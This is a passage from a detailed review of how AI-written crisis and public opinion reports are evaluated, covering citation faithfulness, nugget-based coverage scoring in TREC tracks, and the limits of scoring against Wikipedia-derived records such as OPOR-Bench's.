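| Citation precision (citations) | 76.3% | 5.9% |

By these figures, nearly 18% of claims had no support from their citations. The paper's text gives an inconsistent figure of about 13%. Both rates are high for a document that people would use to direct relief.

Only some of these failures are hallucinations. The researchers classified 5.1% of citations as incorrect, 4.5% as inferred, 4.3% as unnecessary and 3.0% as hallucinations. A citation is inferred when the claim follows from interpreting or combining passages but none of them states it, which is again the problem of checking claims that draw on several documents. A citation may also point to the wrong article when the right one is in the collection, so citation recall can be lower than the report's faithfulness to the collection as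 a whole.

In other ways the test was easier than a public opinion report would be. The documents came from humanitarian organisations and news outlets, not from social media. The system filtered out questions focused on political causes, opinions or blame, which are some of the hardest topics to report faithfully. The annotators checked citations in the answers but not the summaries the system wrote afterwards, which could introduce new errors.

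Guan goes further by automatically linking each sentence in the summary to a specific piece of source text. Every sentence must carry an identifier for that text, and the system drops any sentence without one. This cut the time people needed to verify a claim by a factor of 3.4. However, the linked text may still fail to support the sentence.

### How well models stay within their sources

The cleanest test of faithfulness is to give a model a list of claims and ask it to write using only those. PIC-Bench, by He and colleagues, does this with about 1,200 examples across eight tasks. In six tasks, the model must include every supplied claim and add none. In the other two, summarising news and answering questions about long documents, it may choose which claims to use but still may not add any.

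On the first six tasks, GPT-4o produced a perfect response only 27.9% of the time. A response that leaves out a claim also counts as imperfect, so He et al. overstate the problem when they say models hallucinate in over 70% of outputs. The two tasks that allow omissions are a better guide. On those, the supplied claims supported an average of 90.2% of what GPT-4o wrote, and 67.7% of its responses contained no unsupported claim. That share was 84.0% for short news summaries and 51.3% for the long-document task.

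GPT-4o is now an old model, but the test was also easy. The researchers required the supplied claims to contain no duplicates or contradictions, whereas a crisis collection contains many of both.

Models also struggled when the supplied facts conflicted with what they had learned in training. In one task, the researchers swapped the names of famous people, so that a biography of Oscar Wilde had to credit him with discovering quantum mechanics. GPT-4o's combined score for precision and recall fell from 94.0% on the unaltered biographies to 74.6% on the altered ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.0% because it consistently refused to write false information, which is reasonable for a chatbot. A low faithfulness score therefore does not always mean that a model invented something.

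Newer models still write unfaithful responses. In the FACTS benchmark, which uses documents of up to 32,000 tokens, a response passes only if it answers the request and every claim that needs support has it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the best reports in OPOR-Bench, passed 74.2% of the time. The newer Gemini 3 Pro passed 69.0% of the time, although it came first on the overall leaderboard. These pass rates are rough estimates because the judges were poor at recognising unfaithful responses. In the 2026 comparison by Liu and colleagues, human raters also rated human-written summaries as more faithful than those by models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

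A particular weakness of language models is answering when the documents contain no answer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 models with 32,000 tokens of text, about the size of an average OPOR-Bench collection. Even at their best settings, only seven kept their rate of invented answers below 10%, and the lowest rate was 1.2%. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) shows that avoiding invented answers is a separate skill from using the documents correctly. With 128,000 tokens of text, DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.3% for using the documents correctly, but its fabrication rate was 30.4%, with the fabrications coming in response to questions about things that did not exist.

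A report template can create the same situation. The prompt in OPOR-Bench instructs the model to give the cause of every crisis, even when the articles and posts do not establish one. A guessed cause is the kind of claim that a check against the sources should catch.

Models can also raise their faithfulness scores without becoming more useful. The FACTS judges have to disqualify evasive answers, such as one that says only that a company "faced challenges" when the user asked why its revenue fell. Responses that just join the supplied claims get a perfect score in PIC-Bench, but they averaged 2.0 out of 5 for following the instructions.

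Wang, Wang and Xu (2026) give a less extreme example in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*. They generated several summaries of each set of news articles and selected sentences from them, partly by how well the sources supported each sentence. For one summarisation model, this raised the MiniCheck score from 63 to 85 but reduced the summaries' overlap with human-written ones. Human raters still tended to prefer the summaries made this way, so the lower overlap does not prove that the summaries had lost important facts.

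The faithfulness score could not have settled that question, because an omitted fact produces no claim for the checker to test.

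## Third view: list the facts a good report needs and count them

To catch omitted facts, the third method counts how many items on a list of required facts, or nuggets, the report contains.

### The case for a list

Suppose a model writes about the invented flood: "The toll reported on day 3 was 19. Residents blame the dam operator." The sources support both sentences, so the faithfulness score is 100%. But the report omits the official investigation, and a reader could easily conclude that the operator's responsibility was not in dispute. A checker could find the omission by comparing the report with a list of facts that includes the investigation, but not by checking the two sentences more carefully, because neither is wrong.

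Comparing the report with the reference record would not show the gap, because the record has no entry for an investigation that was open on day 3. Assessors can list the facts a report needs for one event, one date and one kind of reader.

In practice, too, highly faithful summaries can omit many facts. The 2023 paper that introduced the DiverseSumm dataset found that language models' summaries of several news articles were over 90% faithful but covered only about a third of the facts that varied between articles. Those models are now old, but newer tests with different models and scoring show a similar gap.

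### Writing, weighting and matching nuggets

The idea of nuggets comes from research on summaries in the early 2000s. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues, 2024) describes the "pyramid method" of 2004, in which several people summarised the same documents and researchers looked for facts that recurred. In one example, four summaries about the 1988 Lockerbie bombing all mention that two Libyans were accused of it, but only three date the indictment to 1991, so the accusation gets a weight of four and the date a weight of three.

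Collecting several human summaries of every event is expensive, so in later evaluations one or more assessors usually list the facts, called nuggets, and grade their importance directly. Each nugget should be small enough that a report either contains it or doesn't. The assessors then mark which nuggets each sentence of the report contains. One sentence can match several nuggets, but a nugget counts only once even if it appears in several sentences.

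Coverage is recall with the list as the standard:

**coverage = total weight of the nuggets in the report ÷ total weight of all the nuggets**

Suppose the assessors give the latest reported toll and the open investigation a weight of 4 each, and the residents' accusation a weight of 2. The table shows the scores for three possible reports on the flood.

| Report | Nuggets it contains | Unweighted coverage | Weighted coverage |
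|---|---|---|---|
| "Nineteen people died in the flood, which the dam operator caused." | Toll | 1/3 = 33% | 4/10 = 40% |
| "The toll reported on day 3 was 19. Residents blame the dam operator." | Toll, accusation | 2/3 = 67% | 6/10 = 60% |
| "The toll reported on day 3 was 19. Officials are investigating the cause." | Toll, investigation | 2/3 = 67% | 8/10 = 80% |

The second and third reports tie if every fact counts equally. Weighting the facts ranks the report that omits the investigation lower, as an official would want.

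Coverage alone does not penalize a model for inventing things. Deleting the false claim about the dam operator from the first report would leave its score at 40%, because the claim matches no nugget.

It also gives a model no reason to be brief, so some evaluations measure repetition as well:

**redundancy = 1 − (different nuggets matched ÷ total number of matches)**

If the third report also contained the sentence "The death toll stands at 19", it would have three matches but only two different nuggets. Its redundancy would rise from zero to 33%, but its coverage would stay the same.

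### From news updates to crisis timelines

Much of the work on nuggets has taken place at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual event sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Research teams work on the same task and submit "runs", each the full output of one system.

From 2013 to 2015, TREC's Temporal Summarization track asked systems to pick out sentences from a stream of documents as an event unfolded. According to *TREC 2015 Temporal Summarization Track Overview*, by Aslam, Diaz and colleagues, assessors read every edit to the event's Wikipedia article and extracted the new facts, called nuggets, with the time each one appeared. The lists ranged from 10 nuggets for a bombing at the US embassy in Ankara to 226 for reactions to the film *Innocence of Muslims*.

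Assessors graded each nugget's importance from 0 to 3. The track's graded scale is exponential, so a nugget graded 3 is worth about seven times as much as one graded 1. The organisers also adjusted some scores for speed. A system earned half the normal credit for reporting a fact six hours after it appeared on Wikipedia, and one and a half times the normal credit for reporting it six hours before.

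No system both covered a lot and selected well. When the organisers supplied only relevant documents, the run with the best coverage (0.79) had one of the lowest scores for the value of each update (0.02). The run with the most valuable updates (0.18) had a coverage of only 0.17.

CrisisFACTS, which ran in 2022 and 2023, moved closer to the reports that crisis managers need. Systems had to produce daily summaries of disasters from Twitter, Reddit, Facebook and online news (McCreadie and Buntain, 2023). The organisers based their view of what matters on the ICS-209, a form that US emergency managers use to record details of an incident such as casualties, evacuations, damage and shortages of food or water.

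For the first edition, assessors wrote fact lists for eight events, using each event's Wikipedia page, the news articles it cited, and tweets that an earlier project had marked as high priority. They recorded only facts that could go on an ICS-209 form. Of the facts they later matched to a system's output, on average 66% appeared in tweets and 54% in news articles, and each source had many facts that the others lacked. Reddit supplied 13% and Facebook 3%. A list drawn from news alone would therefore have missed much of what the systems found.

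The organisers also used software that measures similarity in wording and meaning to compare the summaries with real ICS-209 reports and with Wikipedia's summaries of the events. The rankings based on Wikipedia differed from those based on the ICS-209 reports, and McCreadie and Buntain suggest this is because Wikipedia serves the general public. A record taken from Wikipedia, like the one OPOR-Bench uses, may therefore be a poor standard for judging reports meant for officials.

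### Why the early coverage scores were so low

The best systems in 2022 covered only 20% to 21% of an event's facts on an average day, although their coverage could build up over several days. Some of the shortfall came from the evaluation, because assessors examined only about 60% of most runs' output and could not add to the list when a system found a relevant fact they had missed.

In 2023 the organisers tried to fix this by building the list from the systems' own output. *CrisisFACTS 2023*, by Buntain, Horne and colleagues, describes how the organisers took up to 32 of the highest-priority items from each run for each day, merged near-duplicates, and asked assessors to label the results. A "useful" fact counted as 1, and a "redundant" fact, which repeated something already in the summary, counted as 0.5. "Poor" facts, which were confusing or lacked a critical detail, and "lagged" facts,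 which belonged in an earlier day's summary, counted as 0.

The highest average coverage was 17.5%, from a system using GPT-3.5. This result is again partly due to the method. The rule for merging duplicates may have been too strict, so systems that reported the same fact in different words appeared to have found different facts. Redundant facts earned half a point each but counted as full facts in the denominator, so even a perfect run could not reach 100%. On the busiest days, assessors also applied hundreds of "useful" labels, far more than 32 items could easily cover.

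A list built from system output also misses any fact that every system omitted. For example, if every model left out the flood investigation, none of them would lose marks for it.

The two editions also use the term "redundancy" differently, which can mislead anyone comparing them. In 2022, McCreadie and Buntain treated a lower redundancy score as better, although their printed formula gives higher scores to summaries with less repetition. In 2023, Buntain and colleagues used the term for a measure of precision, where higher is better.

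These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but one entrant's checks show why coverage should be used with another measure. In *Multi-Query Focused Disaster Summarization via Instruction-Based Prompting*, Seeberger and Riedhammer (2024) used a small Llama 2 model that covered 16% of the facts, about twice the track average. They checked 59 facts it generated and found that 8% were incorrect, 39% lacked a relevant citation and 12% cited the wrong document.

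### Scoring nuggets and citations together

ARGUE, Mayfield and colleagues' framework, combines a list of nuggets with a check of the report's citations. Each nugget is a question with one or more acceptable answers, and each answer is linked to the documents that contain it. A report gets credit for a nugget only if one of its sentences gives an acceptable answer and cites a document that supports it.

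Recall is the share of nuggets that the report answers in this way. Precision is the share of scored sentences that have accurate citations. A sentence that needs no citation, such as an introduction, is not scored. Neither is a sentence that correctly cites a fact not on the list, since another reader might reasonably have wanted that fact.

Mayfield and colleagues score an example 16-sentence report for a Hollywood journalist who wants to know when *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame* were each the highest-grossing film. The rules exclude eleven sentences, and the other five all have accurate citations, so precision is 100%. Recall is only 60%, because the report contains three of the five nuggets. The two missing nuggets are the dates when *Avatar* first took the record and when it regained it, both of which the journalist had asked for.

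The same approach can distinguish the three kinds of flood report that could all score 1 for causes on OPOR-Bench's scale. Suppose the reports all begin "Nineteen people died in the flood", citing the day 3 article, but then differ.

| Second sentence | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "The dam operator caused the flood", citing a resident's post | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| None | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| "Officials are investigating the cause", citing the official post | 2/2 | 2/3 |

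The false accusation lowers precision, saying nothing about the cause leaves recall low, and reporting the investigation improves recall without hurting precision.

However, the first row depends on the assessor rejecting a resident's post as evidence of the cause. ARGUE assumes that the documents are truthful, so an assessor might accept the citation. Since the accusation matches no nugget, the score would then exclude it, and precision would be 1/1.

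ARGUE has rules for two other problems in crisis reporting. When documents give different casualty figures, assessors can group the figures as answers to one question or keep them separate. Mayfield and colleagues suggest grouping them for a general report on a disaster, but keeping them separate for a report on how different news services covered it. Assessors can also create a nugget for information that the request asks for but the collection lacks. If the documents don't give the cause of a disaster, for example, a report would get credit for saying that the cause is unknown, so the scoring would not encourage guessing.

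### What happened when researchers tried it

TREC's NeuCLIR track used ARGUE in 2024 to score English reports written from Chinese, Persian or Russian news. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) explains that each assessor wrote a request, drafted an example report, and turned it into questions that a good report should answer, about 14 per request. After the systems submitted their reports, the assessors revised the questions, marked each as "vital" or "ok", and searched the relevant and cited documents for further answers.

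One team's system, which used GPT-4o, had both the best overall ARGUE score and the highest nugget recall in all three languages.

| Language of the sources | Sentences supported by their citations | Nugget recall |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 84% | 33% |
| Persian | 92% | 30% |
| Russian | 87% | 34% |

A reader who checked the citations in the Persian reports would have found very little wrong, even though about 70% of the required answers were missing or lacked proper support. The length limit is unlikely to be the main reason for these gaps, because the published example sets it at 2,000 characters and the sample reports that assessors wrote for the practice topics were about that long.

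A better explanation for the low recall is that some answers were missing from the collections, though the Russian results weaken it. On average, the Persian collection had no answer to 3.5 of the 14 questions, so even a perfect system could have reached only about 75% recall if the organisers counted those questions. In Russian, an average of less than one question per request lacked an answer, yet recall was hardly any higher.

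NeuCLIR's successor, RAGTIME, has drawn more interest. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) reports 125 runs from 13 teams and the organisers. The track uses news in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian.

### Weighted rubrics and newer results

The DRAGUN track at TREC 2025 instead aimed to help readers decide whether to trust a news article. Systems wrote reports of up to 250 words on the background of each of 30 articles, such as who published it and whether other evidence supports its claims.

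In *Overview of the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track*, Zhang, Smucker and Clarke report that three assessors independently researched each article on the open web, sometimes for several hours. One of them then merged the three sets of questions and answers into a single rubric. A question was worth 4 points if readers "have to know" the answer, 2 if it was "good to know", and 1 if it was "nice to know".

Each answer to a question is worth an equal share of the question's points. One question about The Verge, a technology news site, is worth 4 points and has three answers. A report that gives part of one answer earns half credit for that answer, which is 0.5 ÷ 3 × 4, or 0.67 points. The support score is the report's total points divided by the maximum, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

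Assessors also marked any answer that the report contradicted, and the organisers used the same weights to calculate a separate contradiction score, which distinguishes errors from omissions. Both scores are necessary because some faulty systems, which often printed their instructions instead of a report, had a contradiction score of 0.002, among the best in the track, but a support score of only 0.005.

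The best report-writing system scored 0.230 for support and 0.013 for contradiction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main problem is focus, not factual accuracy. The scores are good evidence that the systems left out much of what the assessors wanted, but weaker evidence that what they wrote was accurate. The contradiction score covers only the facts in the rubric, so a system could invent something on another subject without raising that score. The support scores also understate what the systems could do, because the assessors searched the live web while the reports had to cite a fixed collection of older pages. The 250-word limit also made high support scores harder to reach.

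In another 2025 track, described in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), the leading runs had strict scores of 0.50 to 0.55 for vital nuggets but covered 73% to 84% of the "sub-narratives", or parts of the request. This suggests that the systems addressed most parts of a request but left out many of the essential facts about them. The scores are higher than in DRAGUN or NeuCLIR, but the tasks differ too much for the comparison to show whether models have improved.

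RAG4Reports' *Shared Task*, a 2026 competition, set out to automate more of the process. It invited teams to write reports from four million news documents in English, Chinese, Russian and Arabic. The organisers planned to score the reports with Auto-ARGUE, an automated version of the framework, using several language models to see how much the models agreed. In a second task, teams ranked the systems from RAGTIME 2025, and the organisers compared each ranking with one based on human judgements. Whether models can be trusted to match nuggets is part of the wider question of using them as judges.

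### Finding omissions without a human-written list

Writing a list for each of OPOR-Bench's 463 events would take thousands of hours if three assessors spent several hours on each event. An agency facing a new flood has no list, so it would be useful to detect omissions without one.

The obvious approach is to ask a model what the report should contain. DRAGUN tested a similar approach by having systems propose ten questions that a careful reader should ask about each article. Assessors then judged how well these matched the questions in the human rubric. Perplexity's Deep Research tool scored highest, at 0.354 out of 1, and ChatGPT 5 Pro's equivalent scored 0.231. Both tools received the same instructions as the human assessors.

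The scores are a little harsh, because the organisers removed questions that asked two things at once, and a system could lose credit even if it had another suitable question. Still, a model that misses most of the important questions will fail to notice many of the important facts a report leaves out.

Another option is to compare several models' reports on the same event. If four reports mention the investigation and the fifth doesn't, the fifth has probably left out something important. This takes little work and could be done during a crisis. But like the 2023 edition of CrisisFACTS, it cannot detect a fact that all the reports omit, and models with similar training may well omit the same facts.

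A third approach is to reverse the faithfulness check by splitting the articles and posts into claims and testing whether the report contains each one. This would find every omission, but nearly all of them would be trivial. A short summary has to leave out most of the collection, so somebody would still have to decide which facts matter and list them.

The practical question is therefore who writes the list. Dietz and Yang's *Crucible @ Rag4Reports* describes a system for RAG4Reports that works out nuggets by comparing pairs of reports and identifying what makes one better. Another part of the system collects nuggets first and then writes a report around them. In DRAGUN, the best run from an earlier version of that approach scored 0.173 for support, behind the leader's 0.230.

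When models write both the reports and the lists, a report could score well while omitting something any official would want, because the models may share the same idea of what is important. Mayfield and colleagues insist on human-written lists partly for this reason. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) studies how much systems can gain from knowing hidden details of an evaluation. It uses the NeuCLIR lists because people wrote them without help from a language model, and describes them as the only comparable set available at the time.

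A model could still help with the narrower task of finding omissions that are misleading only because of what else is in the report. The flood investigation, for example, matters much more once the report has mentioned the accusation against the dam operator. An agency could write a few general rules, such as "if the report says that someone is to blame, it must also give the state of any official inquiry", and have a model check whether the collection contains the missing information. These rules would target the omissions most likely to cause harm and would work for events that nobody has studied yet, but they would not measure coverage.

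### Whose list should count?

The main objection to this method is that people disagree about what a good report should contain. Mayfield and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which different people wrote very different summaries of the same material. A low score might therefore mean only that the report includes different facts from the ones the assessor thought important.

Even a single assessor's list is incomplete. When NeuCLIR's assessors read the submitted reports, they found facts they considered crucial but had not listed. They found an average of about 0.6 such facts per report for Russian sources and 1.9 for Persian ones, counting only facts that the cited documents supported.

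Mayfield and colleagues accept the objection and treat nuggets as "opinion, not fact". They argue that the person who writes the request should also judge the reports, so that at least one reader's needs are applied consistently. Their rule against penalising well-cited extra facts also helps, because a model can include facts the assessor didn't think of without losing marks, provided the report stays within the length limit.

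These measures are more useful for comparing systems than for interpreting a single score. If every system is scored against the same incomplete list, the gaps will usually lower all the scores and may not change their order much. A coverage score of 30% is harder to interpret on its own, because a different assessor's list might have given the same report 20% or 40%. Combining several people's lists, as DRAGUN does, reduces any one person's influence but does not remove the problem.

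Assessors are also likely to disagree less when they have a specific reader in mind. In CrisisFACTS, the assessors trained with the ICS-209 form before writing their lists. The rankings based on those lists had an average correlation of 0.79 with the rankings based on real ICS-209 reports, where 1 would mean identical order. The comparison measured text similarity and covered only a few events, so it does not prove that the lists contained the right facts, but it suggests that outsiders can learn roughly what emergency managers want.

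An agency that commissions public opinion reports can write the list itself. It may already have a form listing what its staff need to know, and it can add items that an emergency form lacks, such as who is being blamed and what officials have said in response. Another agency might choose different items, but the commissioning agency's staff are the ones who will act on the report.

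## Does matching the record show that a report is faithful to its sources?

In both versions of the paper, Yu and colleagues use agreement with the record to measure how faithful a model is to its sources. The model does not receive the record, so agreement with it is good evidence of faithfulness only if the record and the sources contain the same facts. Yu and colleagues do not report how often they do.

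### Four possible cases

The sources may or may not support a claim, and the claim may or may not match the record. The invented flood includes examples of all four combinations.

| | Matches the record | Does not match the record |
|---|---|---|
| **The sources support it** | "There was a flood" | "19 people died" |
| **The sources do not support it** | "21 people died" | "The dam operator caused the flood" |

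Checking claims against the record gives the right result for the flood itself and the accusation against the dam operator, but the wrong result for both death tolls. The toll from the day 3 article fails, while the one that could only have come from a model's training data passes.

Average scores can hide these mistakes. Among the claims that the record covers:

**agreement − faithfulness = share that match without support − share that have support but do not match**

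Suppose 10% of a model's claims match the record but are not supported by the sources, and another 10% are supported but do not match. The model's scores for matching and support would be identical, but using the record to judge support would give the wrong result for a fifth of the claims.

The cause of the flood is an even harder case. A faithful report would state that officials are still investigating, which doesn't match the record's "heavy rain". But a model that guessed heavy rain could score 3 or more out of 5 without any information about this particular flood, because heavy rain is the obvious guess for any flood.

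### The case for OPOR-Bench's approach

The best defence of Yu and colleagues is that the news articles come from the reference list of the Wikipedia page behind the record, so the article an editor cited for the death toll may well be in the collection. In the modular method, the model also writes the title and summary from the news articles alone, which are the kind of document the page cites.

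Some overlap is therefore very likely, but a fact on the Wikipedia page can still be missing from the collection. Yu and colleagues collect only news articles, but the source for a final death toll or an established cause may be a government report. Links stop working, and some articles are behind paywalls. The keyword ranking favours articles that closely match the event's name, so it may rank a story about an inquest two years later lower. The collection averages 19 articles per event, while the Wikipedia page for a major disaster can cite hundreds of sources.

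The defence is stronger for some fields than for others. Nearly every article about a flood will mention that it was a flood and where it happened, but far fewer will give the final cost of the damage. The four dates for public attention are a separate case, because human annotators set them from the collection itself.

### Figures that change after the event

Even if the collection contains every article that Wikipedia cites, a report's numbers may differ from the record's because the record is more recent. Death tolls can change for years. *Wikimpacts 1.0* (Li, Thiery and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of the effects of extreme weather, built from Wikipedia pages. The page on the 2021 European floods gave 243 deaths when it was collected in early 2024. By January 2026 it listed 196 deaths in Germany, 39 in Belgium, two in Romania and one each in Italy and Austria, which add up to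 239.

A report that gave 243 deaths would have matched a record based on the first version of the page but not one based on the second, even though neither the report nor its sources had changed. The revision also lowered the death toll, so a scorer can't assume that the highest figure is the latest.

OPOR-Bench's tweets end one month after the event, so they can't contain a toll that officials revised six months later. Yu and colleagues describe no such cut-off for the articles, and some collections may include late stories with the final figure. A model that gave the early toll despite having those stories should lose marks. But the score alone doesn't show whether the final figure was in the model's sources.

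### Errors in the record

A record can also be wrong, and comparing two records of the same disasters is one way to estimate how often. Li and colleagues matched 179 events in their database with EM-DAT. The two databases gave the same death toll for only 32 events (18%) and the same number of injuries for seven out of 77.

This comparison is strict, since it counts 100 deaths and 101 deaths as a disagreement. It also can't show whether either database is wrong. EM-DAT includes missing people whom officials presume dead, but a Wikipedia editor may not. Still, the same reports from a model could get very different scores for deaths depending on which record the researchers chose.

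Some entries in the record are wrong. *A universal severity classification for natural disasters* points out that EM-DAT recorded zero homeless people for the Great East Japan earthquake, although several thousand homes were washed away. A report that described the homeless survivors would have contradicted that entry.

Databases can also differ in what they count as an event. *Spatial-temporal analysis of natural hazards and disasters* compared records for the Greater Horn of Africa from 2010 to 2024. EM-DAT listed 118 floods, and FloodList, a website that reports on flooding, listed 224. It could link only 51 of EM-DAT's floods to a FloodList report. If one database treats a month of flooding as a single disaster and another treats it as three, they will give different death tolls even if neither contains an error.

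Entries are also missing more often for some countries than for others. In *Human and economic impacts of natural disasters*, Jones, Guha-Sapir and Tubeuf (2022) studied EM-DAT's records of natural disasters from 1990 to 2020. Total economic damage was missing for 41.5% of the disasters, and more often for those in lower-income countries. A benchmark that used EM-DAT to check economic damage would therefore mostly be testing reports on richer countries. Total deaths were missing for only 1.3% of the disasters. That is much lower than the 20% in EM-DAT's tutorial, perhaps because the two counts cover different entries or treat blanks and zeros differently.

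OPOR-Bench has another possible source of error, because gpt-4o-mini might have misread the Wikipedia page. In the absence of any published check on the facts it extracted, the closest available evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who used the larger GPT-4o to extract similar facts from Wikipedia and compared the results with hand-made records for 156 events. Their error score for a number is:

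**error = |correct value − extracted value| ÷ (correct value + extracted value)**

The error is 0 for an exact match and approaches 1 as the numbers move apart. If the correct toll is 10, an answer of 11 has an error of about 0.05 and an answer of 100 has an error of about 0.82. For lists, such as the countries affected, the error is the share of distinct items that appear on only one of the two lists.

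| Information about the whole event | Average error |
|---|---|
| Type of event | 0.03 |
| Deaths | 0.03 |
| Dates | 0.05 or less |
| Specific hazards | 0.20 |
| Injuries | 0.21 |
| Countries affected | 0.48 |

These results are reassuring about death tolls. An average error of 0.03 would mean that about 3% of the tolls were wrong if every mistake was as bad as possible, or more if some mistakes were smaller. The list of affected countries was much less reliable, which is a concern because OPOR-Bench's record has a similar field for affected places.

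The comparison is limited because Li and colleagues covered only extreme weather, while more than half of OPOR-Bench's events are human-caused. They also did not test the extraction of causes or involved parties, the two fields that matter most in disputes over blame.

The same formula could fill the gap in OPOR-Bench's rubric for numbers that are close but wrong. The flood report's toll of 19 deaths would have an error of 0.05 against the record's 21, while a toll of 1,900 would have an error of 0.98.

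### What models already know

A model that already knows about an event can match the record without using the sources. This is easy on OPOR-Bench because its events go back to 2012 and were prominent enough to have Wikipedia pages. Developers commonly train language models on Wikipedia, so a model may have seen the page that the record came from.

The simplest way to check whether a model is relying on memory would be to give it the name of each event, without the articles and tweets, and ask for the same report. If it scored nearly as well as it did with the sources, the score against the record would mostly measure its memory. Yu and colleagues report no such test, and they do not mention prior knowledge in the limitations section of the journal version.

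Researchers could also change the documents, for example by replacing a death toll of 21 with 24 in every article, and see which number the model writes. GPT-4o struggled with a similar test in which He and colleagues used altered biographies. The effect might be smaller for crisis reports, since a model probably knows a celebrity's life better than the details of a train crash.

A claim that a model writes from memory can still be faithful to the sources. If a model writes from memory that 21 people died and an article gives the same figure, the article supports the claim. Such a claim is unfaithful only when the sources lack the fact or give a different one.

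This problem probably grows as models improve. The older models that Maynez and colleagues studied were usually wrong when they added something from outside the source article, so checking their output against the truth would have caught most of those additions. A model that remembers more makes more correct additions, and comparing its report with the record won't reveal that they came from outside the sources. Any model trained in 2026 could also have seen pages about every event in the benchmark.

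### Comparing model-written and official reports

Kumar provides the most direct evidence of how far agreement with a record can differ from support in the sources. The October 2026 study compares 121 professional situation reports, from organisations such as the UN's humanitarian office, the Red Cross and UNICEF, with 261 written by models. The reports cover Cyclone Idai in southern Africa, Hurricanes Irma and Maria, the 2017 Puebla earthquake in Mexico and the 2018 floods in Kerala, India.

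Two DeepSeek models wrote the reports using only English-language tweets. For each day with at least 30 tweets about a disaster, the models received up to 400 of those tweets and wrote a report. Each model used two prompts, one generic and one that listed the types of information a situation report should contain.

That list has 15 items, which Kumar calls slots. They include casualties, displacement, health, damage, funding, food, shelter, access problems, sources and the date of the information. To create the list, one of the DeepSeek models labelled the types of information in 56 professional reports on Cyclone Idai. Software then grouped the labels, and Kumar reviewed the 25 groups that appeared in the most reports and merged them into the 15 slots.

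For each slot, a model judge then gave the report 1 point for full coverage, 0.5 for partial coverage and 0 for none. The completeness score is the average over the slots. On Cyclone Idai, the best combination of model and prompt scored 0.827, while the professional reports averaged 0.821. This difference is too small to be meaningful, and three other judges scored the professional reports higher.

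The comparison also favored the models. The best results came from the prompt that listed the slots, so the model had been told what the judge would look for. The judge read only the first 20,000 characters of each report, which cut off more than half of the professional reports on Idai. When Kumar had 12 of the truncated reports from the three main disasters judged in full, their average score rose by 0.056, much more than the models' lead of 0.006.

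Even so, the models covered nearly as many topics as the professionals. Their one consistent weakness was stating the report's date, number and issuing organisation, where they scored lower on every disaster and with every judge Kumar tried. This is to be expected, because a collection of tweets has no issuing organisation.

### How many official figures were in the tweets

Completeness measures whether a report covers a topic, but a report can cover casualties and still give the wrong number. Kumar therefore used software to extract the numbers from each model's report and from all the official reports and tweets from the same day, then looked for exact matches. This check did not use a model judge or the 15 slots.

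| Disaster | Official figures found in the tweets | Models' figures found in the tweets | Models' figures found in official reports | Official figures found in models' reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idai | 14.3% | 85.4% | 14.9% | 11.0% |
| Irma | 14.3% | 90.1% | 16.3% | 5.4% |
| Maria | 19.6% | 85.8% | 15.3% | 8.9% |
| Puebla | 36.2% | 93.2% | 18.9% | 21.0% |
| Kerala | 39.0% | 90.7% | 5.9% | 21.9% |

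Kumar bases the main conclusions on Idai, Irma and Maria, because Puebla and Kerala each had only eight pairs of reports to compare.

Between 85% and 90% of the models' figures on the three main disasters were in the tweets, but about 85% did not match the official reports. Most, like the 19 deaths in the flood example, had support in the sources but no match in the official reports. A researcher who used those reports as the record and treated agreement with them as faithfulness might have wrongly concluded that the models invented most of their numbers.

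An exact match does not prove that two numbers refer to the same thing. An official report might mention 12 clinics on a day when someone tweeted about 12 rescued dogs. Kumar checked a sample by hand to see how often this happened.

| What the software found | Number checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| An official figure was not in the tweets | 50 | 45 |
| An official figure was in the tweets | 25 | 4 |
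| A model's figure was in the tweets | 25 | 24 |

Most of the matches between official reports and tweets were coincidences, but nearly all the matches between models' reports and tweets were real. Applying these rates to the three main disasters suggests that the tweets contained only about 11% of the official figures. The estimate is rough because the samples are small, but it makes the gap between the official reports and the tweets look wider.

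The source ceiling is the share of reference facts that the source collection contains. In Kumar's study it was so low that a better model could not have fixed the problem. A model can't find a figure that isn't in the tweets, and one that supplied it anyway would be relying on memory or guessing. The models' ceiling may have been even lower than these figures, because Kumar searched all of a day's tweets while the models saw at most 400.

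Figures for deaths, injuries and missing people were easier to find than other figures. The models reproduced 33% of the official casualty figures for Idai, 52% for Irma and 12.5% for Maria, compared with 5% to 11% of official figures overall. Some of these matches may also be coincidences, but people probably tweet more about a death toll than about how many water tanks were delivered. A single ceiling for a whole benchmark could therefore be misleading.

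### What Kumar's results mean for OPOR-Bench

Kumar's source ceiling almost certainly overstates the problem in OPOR-Bench. Kumar's models had no news articles, whereas OPOR-Bench supplies articles that Wikipedia cites. Official situation reports also contain many detailed figures about aid deliveries and needs, while OPOR-Bench's record has one death toll and a few other facts. Kumar shows that agreement with a record can be a very poor guide to faithfulness, but does not show that this is the case in OPOR-Bench.

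The tweets were also a small part of what people posted. They came from HumAID, a research dataset of about 77,000 English-language tweets selected from some 24 million. Official figures missing from the sample may have appeared in other tweets, including some in Portuguese or Spanish. Two models from one company wrote all the reports, and other models might use figures differently.

The completeness scores are weaker evidence than the figures. The slots came from the same 56 reports that set the professional average for Idai, which may have favoured the professionals. But one of the DeepSeek models that wrote reports had also suggested the labels, which may have favoured the models. Kumar was the only person to review the slots, and the limit of 25 groups left more than half of the original labels unreviewed.

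A figure that appears in a tweet but not in an official report could be a rumour or a correct local count that the agencies left out.

### The LT4CPR shared task

The same issue affects a new competition for systems that write situation reports. LT4CPR's *Shared Task on Situation Report Generation* (2026) asked teams to turn social media posts about crises into structured reports covering effects, needs and the response. The organisers planned to release the test data on 1 September and collect the teams' reports six days later.

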